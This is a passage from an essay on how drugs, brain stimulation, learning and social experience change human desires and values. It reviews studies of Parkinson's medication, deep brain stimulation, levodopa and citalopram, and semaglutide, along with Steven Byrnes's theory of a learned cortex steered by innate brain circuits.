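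Patients' beliefs may change along with their desires. *Characteristics of behavioural addiction in Parkinson's disease patients* studied 32 patients who reported compulsive behaviour. Nearly all of them showed at least one feature of drug addiction, most often high expectations of the behaviour and mistaken beliefs about it. For example, a patient with a new desire to gamble may wrongly believe he is about to win, which strengthens the desire.

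One of the nine people interviewed, a 67-year-old man, took up nude sunbathing and massage parlours while on ropinirole, though neither had interested him before. When he tried to come off the drug, his Parkinson's symptoms returned and he found it "unbearable". He wanted his old dose back and said, "I'd rather be hypersexual than slightly weird". This does not show that he preferred his new desires, because the old dose also let him move normally. His choice is also hard to interpret because he was still taking a reduced dose when he made it, and he suspected that he was addicted to the drug.

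Stopping the drug does not always end the desire. Four of the nine patients had stopped taking the drug they suspected of causing it, but clinic notes still described three of them as hypersexual, one less severely than before. Sensitization can outlast a drug by months, which might explain this, but a simpler explanation is that all three were still taking levodopa.

### Apathy after the drugs are cut

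The opposite change often follows deep brain stimulation. Surgeons implant thin electrodes, usually in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement. A device under the skin sends electrical pulses through them, and doctors can adjust the pulses from outside the body. Patients then move better and need less medicine.

Thobois, Ardouin and colleagues (2010), in *Non-motor dopamine withdrawal syndrome after surgery for Parkinson's disease*, followed patients for a year after deep brain stimulation surgery. Doctors had quickly cut the patients' dopamine drugs. *The effect of deep brain stimulation on the non-motor symptoms* reports that 34 of the 63 patients became apathetic, on average between four and five months after surgery. Apathy here means starting fewer things on one's own, pursuing fewer goals and being less emotionally involved in what one does.

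The apathy does not seem to come from a general loss of mental ability. *Subthalamic stimulation in Parkinson's disease* also describes 63 patients a year after surgery. They were taking 73 per cent less dopamine medication, their movement without drugs had improved by 45 per cent, and their overall cognitive score had not changed. Such scores mostly measure memory, attention and reasoning, and would not detect a subtle loss of moral or social knowledge. But the unchanged score makes it unlikely that patients lost interest in their former aims because they no longer understood them. Similarly, the rats that had lost almost all their dopamine still enjoyed sweet tastes but did not seek food.

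Thobois and colleagues blamed the rapid withdrawal of the drugs, but medication cannot be the whole explanation. *Treatment of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease and Implications for Underlying Pathophysiology* cites a meta-analysis in which apathy increased after the operation whether or not doctors had reduced the drugs. The exact position of the electrodes also seems to matter. Some patients, though, became less apathetic when doctors switched the stimulation on.

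### Stimulation, mood and personality

Changing the current can affect mood directly. *Mood Effects After Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* reports that stimulating the subthalamic nucleus can cause mania or a milder form of it, and that doctors can reverse these effects by changing the settings. In one early case, the current made a patient laugh and feel real amusement. The usual explanation is that the current spreads into parts of the nucleus connected to emotional circuits.

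Deep brain stimulation can also produce unpleasant states. *Stimulation dependent induction of fear and depression in deep brain stimulation* describes a 58-year-old man with no signs of anxiety or depression before surgery who felt severe, acute fear that depended on the stimulation and was not explained by anything he had learned about the world.

A change of mood differs from a change in what someone cares about, although mania can lead a person to do things he would normally reject. Researchers disagree about whether stimulation also changes personality. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, forty patients filled in questionnaires before surgery and after three months of stimulation. They rated themselves as less persistent afterwards, and their relatives said the patients thought ahead less. The study had no comparison group, and the patients'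 medicines had changed too.

Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, point out that the field lacks randomised trials. The disease itself progresses and can affect behaviour, so comparing people before and after surgery will mix its effects with those of the stimulation. *Deep Brain Stimulation* notes that scholars have not agreed on a definition of personality, and a broad definition will produce more cases of change than a narrow one. Nobody therefore has a reliable figure for how common personality change is after deep brain stimulation.

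Individual patients can also report opposite effects from the same operation. Two of the people Tayim and colleagues interviewed had electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus on both sides. One thought the stimulation had made his hypersexuality worse, and the other thought it had reduced it.

### Paying to spare a stranger pain

Gambling and sex are not moral concerns, and none of these studies measured how much patients cared about other people. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) came closer in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, which tested whether a single dose of a drug could change how much healthy people would give up to protect a stranger. In one experiment, 89 volunteers took either a placebo or 30 milligrams of citalopram, a common antidepressant that increases the effect of serotonin, another signalling chemical. In the other, 86 volunteers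 took either a placebo or 150 milligrams of levodopa. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had received which.

Two volunteers came to each session but never met. The researchers first adjusted an electric shock to the wrist until each person found it mildly painful. The volunteer then made 172 choices between a smaller sum of money with fewer shocks and a larger sum with more shocks. The volunteer always kept the money, but the shocks went to the volunteer in half of the choices and to a stranger in the other half. At the end, a computer picked one choice and carried it out. The choices were anonymous, so sparing the stranger could not improve the volunteer's reputation.

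The researchers estimated how much each person disliked causing harm. If we leave out an adjustment for the extra weight people give to losses, their formula is:

V = (1 − h)m − hs

V is how attractive the more painful option is, m is the extra money, s is the number of extra shocks, and h is the person's aversion to harm, between 0 and 1. With money in pounds, a person whose h is 0.2 will accept one more shock for anything over 25p, because 0.8 × 0.25 equals 0.2 × 1. If h is 0.4, the extra money must be more than about 67p. Each person has one h for shocks to themselves and another for shocks to the stranger.

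Citalopram had the clearer effect:

| Who received the shock | Price per shock on placebo | Price per shock on citalopram |
|---|---|---|
| The volunteer | 35p | 60p |
| The stranger | 44p | 73p |

Over the whole experiment, people on citalopram chose about 30 fewer shocks for themselves and 35 fewer for the stranger. The drug did not change how painful they found the shocks. It raised the price they put on shocks to themselves and to the stranger by a similar proportion, so it seems to have made people more averse to harm in general, not more concerned about others in particular.

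Levodopa affected the gap between the two prices. On a placebo, people wanted more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves. On levodopa this gap was no longer significant, and people gave the stranger about ten more shocks than those on a placebo did. This result is much weaker, because it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04) and levodopa had no significant effect on the price for the stranger alone. The two drugs also did not differ significantly in their effect on the gap.

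It is also unclear whether levodopa reduced people's concern for others. Crockett and colleagues suggest that people may spare strangers partly out of caution, because they do not know how much a shock hurts someone else. If dopamine makes them more certain, they could give more shocks while caring just as much, because their belief has changed. Alternatively, people may feel relief when a shock is meant for someone else, and levodopa may turn that relief into eagerness for the money. The two explanations predict effects in different parts of the brain, but the experiment included no brain scans.

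Even so, this is better evidence about caring than the answers psychopaths and patients with vmPFC damage gave to imaginary dilemmas, because it involved real money and real shocks. A pill could change how much people would pay to avoid hurting someone, apparently without giving them a new moral argument.

### Semaglutide and drinking

Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, imitates a gut hormone that reduces appetite. After patients reported that they had also lost interest in alcohol, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues tested the drug in 48 people who drank heavily and were not trying to cut down (*Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, 2025). Participants received weekly injections of either semaglutide or a placebo. The semaglutide dose was 0.25 milligrams for four weeks and 0.5 milligrams for the next four, compared with up to 2.4 milligrams for weight loss.

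Before and after these eight weeks, the researchers offered people in the trial their favourite drink in a laboratory. Participants could earn money by waiting up to 50 minutes, and then had two hours to drink as much as they liked within a safe limit. Those on semaglutide drank less, although only 25 people had complete results for this test. In everyday life they also craved alcohol less and had fewer drinks on the days they drank. But they drank on as many days as before, and their average intake over all days did not fall significantly more than in the placebo group.

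The injections contained no information about alcohol, and the participants had not set out to drink less. The drug therefore probably lowered their desire directly, without changing their beliefs about the risks and pleasures of drinking. However, the trial did not measure those beliefs. Someone who feels full after one glass may learn that a second is no longer enjoyable, which would change what they expect as well as what they want. People who lost weight may also have guessed that they were on the real drug.

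In an earlier trial, a related drug, exenatide, did not reduce drinking overall. The trial enrolled 127 people seeking treatment, but only 58 completed it, according to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*. Hendershot and colleagues think semaglutide is simply more effective.

### How far this resembles a goal dial

A doctor can strengthen or weaken a desire by changing a dose, without teaching the patient anything. If the brain had a goal module, adjusting it would have a similar effect but would also let the doctor choose the goal. These treatments are much less selective. Six of the eleven Mayo Clinic gamblers also had strong urges to eat, drink, shop or have sex. Semaglutide reduced drinking, but it also reduced body weight and, among the 13 smokers in the trial, the number of cigarettes smoked. Salt hunger in rats was more selective, changing their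 response to one lever but not to the others.

The same drug also affects people differently. Most patients on agonists in the Weintraub survey had no compulsive behaviour. Dose does not fully explain the difference. *Characteristics of behavioural addiction in Parkinson's disease patients* compared 32 patients with compulsive behaviour to 32 without it, and the two groups were on equivalent doses. Those with compulsive behaviour reported having been keener on new and exciting experiences before they fell ill. The Spanish patients with compulsive behaviour were also more likely to have had such problems earlier in life.

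The drugs often seem to strengthen a desire the person already has. *Psychosis and concurrent impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease* describes a man who had played cards with friends twice a week since he was 20 and never lost much. At 52, on pramipexole and levodopa, he switched to slot machines and played alone every night until his family ran short of money. One exception is a 41-year-old Mayo Clinic patient who had never gambled before he took an agonist and lost $5,000 online within months. But even he did not need to learn a new value first, because almost anyone can see the attraction of winning money. By contrast, a drug might make the anthropologist in the village bolder or quicker to anger, and she might then fight more often, but she would not be fighting for honour unless she had also come to see it as worth fighting for.

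## The theory of a learned cortex steered by innate circuits

Drugs and brain stimulation can strengthen or weaken a desire, but these effects do not explain why a person has it, or why one person comes to care about honour and another does not. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, proposed an explanation in a series of online posts in 2022, which he revised in January 2026. He traces every human desire, including the desire for justice, to a small and largely innate part of the brain that trains the rest. He studies the brain because he expects future AI to work in a similar way.

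### Two parts of the brain

Byrnes divides the brain according to whether a part is useful before it has learned anything. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* he argues that signals from the cortex, striatum, cerebellum, hippocampus and amygdala are at first no more useful to the animal than random ones, and become useful only through learning during its lifetime. He calls these parts the learning subsystem and estimates that they make up more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the steering subsystem, which works from birth.

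The learning subsystem still has a great deal of innate structure. Genes set its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and how fast each region learns at each age. An empty memory stick also has a complicated design, but it holds nothing useful until someone saves something to it.

The steering subsystem can also change with experience, but only in narrow ways. One circuit in the hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive the more fights it wins, and another increases a rat's normal appetite for salt after repeated dangerous shortages. Such a circuit stores only one or a few numbers, whereas the cortex can store a model of the world.

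In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to tax software, which is full of specific rules, such as which form to attach in Texas. The brain's rules might include getting goosebumps when cold, or feeling hungry, finding food more rewarding and becoming less fertile when underfed. Some rules produce behaviour without the learning subsystem. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects a bird overhead and connects directly to another that makes them run away.

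Other rules train the learning subsystem, mainly by sending it reward signals. Adam Marblestone, who proposed in 2016 that evolution had built many specialised training signals into the brain, describes his version of the theory in the magazine *Asterisk*. The learning subsystems of people and squirrels have much the same structure, but people learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts. Marblestone attributes this difference to what their innate circuits reward.

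### Why genes cannot attach a feeling to an idea

Evolution could make people honest by connecting the neurons that represent honesty to a reward circuit only if genes could specify which neurons those are. If the cortex starts nearly blank, babies have no concept of honesty, and genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent it.

A mouse's visual cortex may learn to recognise the dark, expanding shape of a bird overhead, but it may not, and the genes cannot specify which cells would do so. A reaction that has to work the first time therefore needs its own detector. In mammals the superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem, detects such cues, while the visual cortex learns to recognise other things. Taste signals also go to both the cortex and a separate area in the brainstem. The neuroscientist David Linden considers this duplication clumsy design, but Byrnes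 thinks that any brain of this kind needs both systems. Innate detectors can respond to screams, snakes and sweetness, but genes could not provide one for the smell of a particular tree, which has to be learned.

Many things that move people are more like the tree than the snake. Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires and feeling ashamed. The shame comes largely from innate circuits, but those circuits have no representation of scientists or admiration. He treats the question of how an abstract idea can set off an innate reaction as a version of the symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's name for the question of how abstract symbols connect to things in the world.

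### From a thought to a reaction and back

Byrnes's answer is that the brain contains Thought Assessors, learned circuits that each predict one thing the steering subsystem is about to do. One might predict crying, another goosebumps and another the release of a stress hormone. He thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and nearby structures, including part of the amygdala. The most important one predicts valence, the brain's overall rating of a thought as good or bad.

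Suppose a woman thinks of walking home by the river. The neurons active in that thought send signals to her Thought Assessors, and each assessor makes a prediction. These predictions form a short list of scores, which innate circuits can use even though they have no concept of a river. Her steering subsystem combines the scores with its own information about hunger, pain and temperature, and assigns the thought a valence. If the valence is positive, the thought persists and can guide what she does. If it is clearly negative, her cortex drops the thought and produces another.

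The loop also trains the assessors and the cortex. The steering subsystem sends each assessor a signal about the reaction that occurred, and the assessor changes its connections to predict that reaction better next time. The cortex becomes more likely to produce the kinds of thought that have had positive valence.

Often the steering subsystem has no independent evidence about whether a thought is good. A cold man may walk for thirty seconds to fetch a sweater from upstairs before anything good happens. Byrnes thinks that during the walk the subsystem uses the assessor's guess as the valence, so the man keeps walking. Once he puts the sweater on, its warmth is direct evidence, and the subsystem overrides the guess. The assessor learns from this to predict the next override.

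Byrnes illustrates the same process with a story by David Burns, who writes about therapy for anxiety. As a schoolboy, Burns was terrified of heights, and a teacher had him stand at the top of a ladder until the fear passed. It vanished suddenly after about fifteen minutes, and he later enjoyed working on ladders. In Byrnes's interpretation, the assessors were still predicting danger when an innate circuit shut the fear reaction down, and the mismatch retrained them. One man's memory cannot confirm this interpretation, but the story fits the common experience that argument alone rarely cures a phobia.

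### The first taste of a cake

Byrnes's main example is his wish for another slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake. Before his first bite, he would have said and believed that it would be delicious, but he did not expect this "viscerally". His cortex contained the belief, but his Thought Assessors had not yet learned to predict his reaction to the cake.

Suppose his valence assessor gives the thought "I am about to eat this cake" a value of 2. He takes a bite, taste signals reach his brainstem, and the innate circuits override the estimate with a 10. The prediction error is 10 − 2, or 8. If the assessor corrects half of its error with each bite, its estimate rises to 6 after the first bite, 8 after the second and 9 after the third. The idea of eating the cake now has a high value, although the innate circuits still contain no concept of cake.

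This is close to the formula for reward prediction error, except that Byrnes thinks the brain estimates something closer to the next override than to the sum of all later rewards. He points out that stubbing a toe does not seem twice as bad if it hurts for forty seconds instead of twenty.

Two years later the cake crosses his mind. The more seriously he considers getting one, the more strongly the thought activates the idea of eating it. Suppose that the guess is 9 multiplied by the strength of the activation:

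| Thought | Activation | Guessed value |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering the cake idly | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Wondering whether to have one for his birthday | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Deciding to order one from the bakery | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Lifting a forkful to his mouth | 1 | 9 |

Each thought tends to replace the one above it because it has a higher value, so he moves from a daydream to a phone call. The multiplication is a simplification, because a vivid fantasy of the cake might activate the idea more strongly than a search for a cash machine, even though the search does more to obtain the cake. Byrnes does not claim to know how the brain marks a thought as part of a real plan. But people can tell plans from fantasies, so he assumes that some signal in the cortex marks the difference and that the assessors learn to use it early in life.

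Now suppose he feels sick as he is about to ring the bakery. Another assessor predicts that the call will lead to eating, and the innate circuits, which also receive signals about the nausea, subtract 6. The plan's value falls from 5.4 to −0.6 and he puts the phone down. If he then thinks of himself as someone who plans ahead, and this adds 2, the value becomes 1.4 and he makes the call, though he has learned nothing new about the cake.

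If a guest's innate circuits returned 0 at every bite, her assessor's prediction would fall from 2 towards 0, no matter how well she knew the cake.

The essay *Social agency*, written in 2023 and posted in 2026, objects that people usually make long-range plans by copying habits, rather than by searching their knowledge of the world for a way to get what they want. Someone orders a cake a week ahead because he has learned that people do this, and school-leavers look at universities because it is the normal thing to do. The essay also raises the question of how a brain could learn that ordering leads to cake when the reward comes a week later.

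Byrnes's theory answers the question about delay fairly well. The idea of getting lunch is active while a person sits on the bus to the restaurant and still active at the first bite, so the value does not have to travel back through every second in between. The objection about copying is harder to answer, and most people may well find their plans that way. But copying does not explain why they want the cake, and the essay itself attributes copied habits to rewards that depend on other people's approval, which Byrnes would also trace to the steering subsystem.

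### Evidence from mice, birds and flies

If genes specify many separate reactions in the steering subsystem but only general learning rules elsewhere, the steering subsystem should need more kinds of cells. Marblestone cites a 2023 atlas of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate number of the brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and the rest of the brainstem. The theory predicts this, but the evidence is indirect. Many of those cells may control breathing or posture without training anything, and the count does not show that the cortex starts blank.

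Studies of particular circuits give more direct evidence. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant, so a lonely mouse seeks company and is more sociable when it finds some. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found another hypothalamic circuit that combines a mouse's internal drive with social contact to control mating. Byrnes adds that rodents have small groups of hypothalamic cells for aggression and for parenting. Innate circuits therefore deal with social life as well as food and warmth. Mouse experiments cannot settle whether similar circuits in humans also underlie a concern for justice.

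Songbirds provide evidence that a reward signal can depend on something the animal has learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note moves closer to or further from the memorised song. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, and it performs its current version of the song. Genes could not supply the memory of a particular tutor's song, so some learned circuit must contribute to the signal. Marblestone thinks this circuit works like a Thought Assessor, which is a plausible interpretation of the recordings.

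The theory also requires many separate training signals, not one general reward. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind sends signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. Marblestone regards this as a sign that the arrangement is ancient. He says the theory is far from validated in its details, and expects that testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects and several years.

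### Doubts about a blank cortex

Newborns should be the best test of whether the cortex starts nearly blank. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper in which Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argue that the cortex does not control a newborn's eyes, face or limbs and takes over gradually during the first year or later. But infant studies are difficult, partly because a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn. Researchers have also argued for decades over whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out his tongue or stick out their tongues at anything interesting, including flashing lights.

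Byrnes also relies on the structure of the learned regions. The areas of cortex that handle vision, language and planning look broadly alike, which is what we would expect if they all used one learning method on different inputs. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals, and Byrnes doubts that a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify the connections of each one. If the fine wiring is random, the cells that receive its output have to learn what it means. He says his confidence comes mostly from how many facts about psychology he has explained on this assumption. That is a reason to take the theory seriously, but he chose the facts and judged the explanations himself.

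Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold instead that evolution gave the cortex specialised modules. In lecture slides, the neuroscientist Zador concludes that the brain comes "mostly prepackaged". His examples include a region of human cortex specialised for faces, language areas with a standard layout, and Koko, a gorilla who learned a thousand signs but no syntax.

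These examples do not refute Byrnes, because he accepts that large-scale wiring is innate. He also thinks that brainstem circuits direct a newborn's attention to faces and speech, so a region with the right connections and extensive experience with faces could become a face area by learning. An area of cortex that did something useful before it had learned anything would be stronger evidence against him. The dispute matters here because, if the cortex contained innate concepts, genes could connect a concept such as "cheat" directly to an innate reaction. People might then care about cheating as soon as they understood it, and Byrnes's reason for expecting a gap between knowing and caring would not apply to that concept.

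Another doubt is that the theory resembles the "triune brain", which Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan made popular in the 1960s and 1970s. They described a reptilian brain at the bottom, a limbic system around it and a rational neocortex on top, added in that order during evolution. Biologists have since rejected this account because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three layers.

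Byrnes agrees that MacLean was wrong, and thinks the two subsystems in his own theory are both very old. In fruit flies, for example, smell signals go both to the mushroom body for learning and to a separate region that he treats as innate. Byrnes also divides the brain differently. MacLean grouped the hypothalamus with the amygdala and hippocampus, whereas Byrnes puts the hypothalamus in the steering subsystem and the other two in the learning subsystem. The objection therefore applies less to his version of the theory than to some popular ones, which still divide the brain into an "old brain" and a "new brain".

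### How tightly reward fixes values

Byrnes claims that even compassion and justice come directly or indirectly from innate reward, and he repeats this in his announcement of the revised series, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. He imagines a man on hunger strike for freedom. Byrnes thinks the man's love of freedom comes from innate drives, as his hunger does, though many people would say it comes from reason. If someone keeps asking the man why he wants freedom, he eventually reaches something that just seems good to him. Unless an innate reaction settles what that is, he could as easily have starved himself for an arbitrary cause, such as the right to iron creases out of banknotes.

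Byrnes also compares the brain to MuZero, a program that learns games from reward. If its reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never start to fight for justice. A learner of this kind therefore needs some source of motivation. Applying this argument to people relies on David Hume's view that facts about what is never imply what ought to be. Byrnes accepts this view, but some philosophers reject it.

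Even if all values start from innate reward, reward may not determine what they become. Beren Millidge, who also works on neuroscience and AI, agrees that innate rewards shape adult values significantly, but he thinks they constrain those values only loosely and gives more weight to language and social learning. He describes his disagreement with Byrnes as one of degree. Byrnes's claim is compatible with this view because it includes the word "indirectly". Two children with the same innate wish for approval could grow up to value duelling in one village and forgiveness in another. If Millidge is right, someone with a complete map of the steering subsystem could explain why people want approval but could not predict which of these a child would come to value.

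### Whether the steering subsystem is a goal module

According to Byrnes, the programmers of a brain-like AI would have a "reward function slot" in their code and could put anything in it. This sounds like the goal slot that Belrose and Pope describe. The steering subsystem is the nearest thing to such a slot in the human brain, because it is a distinct part and changes in it alter what an animal pursues, as salt hunger does in rats.

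The steering subsystem cannot be a goal module, because it contains no concept of honesty or justice. When a woman returns a lost wallet because it belongs to someone else, her concept of ownership is in her cortex, her Thought Assessors connect it to a reaction, and her innate circuits produce that reaction. Transplanting her steering subsystem into someone who had never heard of property would not make that person honest. If surgeons removed her social instincts but left her cortex alone, she could still explain why the wallet should go back, but the thought of keeping it would eventually stop troubling her. Byrnes therefore rejects the common idea that the cortex is a person's true self and the hypothalamus a source of alien urges, and compares the two to gears in one machine.

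Changing a goal module would also replace the goal at once, whereas a learned assessor would adjust with experience. Suppose that the innate circuits of the man who loves prinsesstårta stopped responding to its taste. His assessor would still give the thought of eating it a 9, so he would still ring the bakery. He would lose interest only after the first bite lowered the guess to 4.5 and the second to 2.25. Salt hunger acts faster, since it changed the rats' behaviour before they tasted the salt again.

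A lasting change to the innate circuits would eventually alter what a person knows as well as what they want. For example, a baby whose innate circuits did not direct its attention to faces and voices would learn less about people. An adult's values therefore depend on both the learned and innate subsystems.

### The theory and the clinical cases

Byrnes uses high-functioning sociopaths as evidence for his theory. He says they can pass a quiz about honour or justice but are not motivated by either. He suggests that each social instinct varies in strength between people and is effectively absent in some. He also cites Jon Ronson's account of a programme that tried to teach psychopaths empathy and left them better at faking it. Byrnes does not claim that sociopaths lack every social drive, since they are more interested in manipulating people than toys.

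This explanation fits the psychopaths described earlier, because their condition usually appears in childhood, they judge most cases much as other people do, and their mistakes occur mainly where a victim's feelings matter. It does not fit as well with the experiments in which psychopaths responded more normally when researchers asked them to empathise. An absent instinct could not produce that change, though a weak one might respond to deliberate attention. There is also no direct evidence that the fault is in the hypothalamus or brainstem. Brain scans found differences largely in regions such as the insula and ventral striatum, which belong to the learning subsystem. Weak innate signals could have left those regions poorly trained, but a fault that began in the learned regions could produce the same differences.

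The vmPFC is part of the cortex and so belongs to the learning subsystem. EVR's surgeons removed tissue from it and left his hypothalamus and brainstem alone, yet much of his concern for others and for himself disappeared. This is compatible with Byrnes's claim that all motivation originates in the steering subsystem, because an innate reaction can affect a decision only if the right thoughts trigger it. Damage anywhere along the route from thought to reaction could disconnect a person's knowledge from the reaction while leaving both intact.

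Results from the gambling task support this interpretation. Patients with vmPFC damage, including the two adults injured as infants, reacted normally to unpleasant events but not before risky choices, when the reaction would have to come from a learned prediction. In Byrnes's terms, their assessors may not have received usable signals about what was coming. But Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis explains these results equally well, and Byrnes's theory did not predict that the vmPFC in particular would matter so much.

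The theory suggests that people with weak social instincts should react too little even to harm that has plainly happened, while people with vmPFC damage should react to that harm but not to harm they have to infer. The two groups' moral judgments differ in roughly this way. Psychopaths in the Wisconsin prison excused accidents in which the victim died, while patients with vmPFC damage judged accidents normally but were lenient about failed attempts to kill. This evidence is suggestive at best, because both studies were small and the participants judged written stories rather than real harm.

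Parkinson's drugs fit the theory less well. In Byrnes's account, dopamine neurons carry the training signals to the Thought Assessors, so a drug that imitates dopamine could teach the brain to overvalue whatever the patient is doing. That would explain why a man who had always played cards became a compulsive gambler. But a learned value should outlast the drug until disappointing experience corrects it, as with the cake. George's urge to gamble instead faded within two days of his last dose. Berridge's factor κ, which raises the pull of a cue only while the brain is in a certain state, explains this more easily. Byrnes could add a similar factor to his theory, since his innate circuits already do something like this for salt, but it would have to affect several rewards at once.

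## How people come to hold values they first only understood

People who marry into a vegetarian family, join a church or emigrate often come to care about things they once knew only as other people's concerns. In Byrnes's theory, this happens when an idea becomes linked to an innate reaction through the Thought Assessors. But people understand many values that never become linked to such a reaction, and the theory does not predict which ones will.

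### People who understand and stay unmoved

The anthropologist could spend ten more years in the village without coming to care about honour. She believes that the villagers think honour is worth fighting for, but she does not think so herself, and her friends and reputation are elsewhere.

A con artist needs to understand his victims' values more precisely than they do. He has to predict when a lonely widow will trust him and how a loyal friend would behave in his place. He applies these values to new cases every day without adopting them, so practice in applying a value is not enough to make someone hold it. He also profits from treating those values as tools.

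A lawyer who argues for a side she privately thinks should lose usually keeps her opinion, but not always. In 2012 Zev Eigen and Yair Listokin reported that law students randomly assigned to one side of a practice case for a competition tended to think their side had the better legal argument. This was a change in their beliefs about the case, not in their values. Still, the con artist and the anthropologist show no such drift, whereas the students had joined a team and wanted it to win.

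### Believing that one's group values something

Carruthers, in *A Domain-General Adaptation for Tribal Value-Acquisition*, proposes that people have an innate mechanism that turns a belief about value into a feeling. If a girl learns that her people forbid eating a certain fish, he says, she begins to find it somewhat repellent, even if she has never tasted it and nobody has scolded her. Ordinary reward learning then strengthens or weakens this initial value. He thinks the mechanism's signal starts in the outer parts of the prefrontal cortex and acts on the vmPFC and the ventral striatum.

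He traces the mechanism to how people lived for most of human history. Tribes averaged about 1,000 adults, who mostly shared the same tastes, rituals and rules, and people who stood out risked ridicule or exile. Pretending to believe in the rules would have worked less well than believing in them, because others can often spot pretenders, and pretenders give in to temptation more often.

Some evidence comes from studies of invented groups. Children who heard that "Squarefaces are good, Thinfaces are bad" changed their attitudes on an indirect test, but repeatedly pairing the faces with pleasant or unpleasant things did not have this effect. People also favour members of a group to which an experimenter has just assigned them at random. In one study, the people who gave most to their new group showed the strongest activity in the ventral striatum when another member received something good.

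Carruthers also discusses the finding that people who pick one of two things they had rated equally tend to like it more afterwards. Psychologists have often attributed this to a wish to see oneself as consistent or sensible. But the effect also occurs in people with severe amnesia, who soon forget the choice, and in children under three. In one experiment, participants saw two brief flashes, pressed a button and were then told that they had chosen Paris over London for a holiday. They had chosen nothing, yet they rated Paris more highly afterwards. Carruthers suggests that people infer from their own behaviour that the chosen thing must be better, and that this belief changes how they feel. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

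He calls his argument speculative, and it is weakest for moral rules. He infers that children internalise rules through belief because they do it too quickly and reliably for ordinary reward learning. But a child who protests when others break a rule may want an adult's approval. Psychopathic offenders are another difficulty. They know that their society forbids assault, so they should feel some aversion to it if he is right. Perhaps their beliefs do not affect their feelings, or perhaps Levy is right that they do not really believe the act is wrong.

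If Carruthers is right, the anthropologist could still change. She might marry a villager and have children whom the neighbours would judge by the code. She would then start to think of the code as what "we" expect, although she would know no more about it than before.

### Feeling for one person

The psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades testing whether empathy makes people want to help others for the others' sake. In 1982 he and Miho Toi played students a recorded interview with Carol, a student who had broken both legs in a car accident and was falling behind. They told some listeners to imagine how Carol felt and others to concentrate on the information. All of them could then offer to go over lecture notes with her. Some expected to see her in class every week, while others believed she would study at home.

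| Instruction | Offered help when they expected to see Carol | Offered help when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine how she feels | 81% | 71% |
| Concentrate on the information | 76% | 33% |

Among the people who imagined Carol's feelings, most of those who would never see her still offered help, although they could have escaped any distress more easily by going home. This suggests that they were not helping only to stop being upset. In-Mind's *Altruism*, written by psychologists who ran such experiments, describes the general method, which is to change the situation so that people with a selfish motive would behave differently from people concerned for the other person.

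Batson's group later tested two other selfish motives. People might help to avoid guilt or disapproval, so the researchers gave some participants a good excuse to refuse, such as that most others had refused. Those who felt strong empathy still tended to help. People might also help to feel proud or receive praise. If so, they should be disappointed when someone else solves the problem first, but participants with strong empathy were about as pleased as when they had solved it themselves. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, concluded that these results strongly supported the existence of altruistic motives.

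Robert Cialdini and his colleagues replied that empathy may blur the line between oneself and the other person, so that helping them is partly helping oneself. *Building long-term empathy* notes that taking someone's perspective does often produce a feeling of merging with them. The dispute is also partly about the word "altruism", which philosophers and scientists use in different senses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*.

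The kind of perspective people take matters too. *Emotion regulation of others' positive and negative emotions* describes an experiment by Batson in which participants decided whether they or another person would get the more attractive of two tasks. Imagining themselves in the other person's place, as con artists often do, did not make them more generous, but imagining the other person's feelings did.

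Both groups of students heard the same facts about Carol, so the difference in their behaviour came from what they attended to. Similarly, the psychopathic offenders who watched films of hands responded more normally once researchers told them to feel with the people on screen. But the students probably already thought that people in trouble deserve help, so their offers to share lecture notes don't show that they adopted a new value. Another of Batson's experiments, described in *Building long-term empathy*, comes closer to showing a change in values. People took the perspective of one member of a stigmatised group, such as a person with AIDS or a convicted criminal, and their attitudes to the whole group improved.

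### Conversations on the doorstep

Batson's participants were laboratory volunteers. Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested whether something similar could work on people who had not asked for it. They recruited 1,825 voters in Miami by post for what looked like an unrelated series of online surveys, then assigned 913 to a conversation about transgender people and 912 to one about recycling. Canvassers knocked on their doors unannounced, and 501 voters answered.

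The main conversation lasted about ten minutes. The canvasser asked for the voter's opinion, showed a video with arguments on both sides, and asked about a time when others had judged the voter for being different. The canvasser then encouraged the voter to see a parallel between that experience and the lives of transgender people.

Voters who had this conversation rated their feelings towards transgender people about 10 points higher on a thermometer-like scale than those who had talked about recycling. The difference remained in the last survey, three months later. By comparison, Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. Support for a law against discrimination also rose, by about a third of a point on a scale from −3 to +3, but only after the surveys began to define the word "transgender". An opposing advertisement lowered support in both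 groups but did not close the gap between them.

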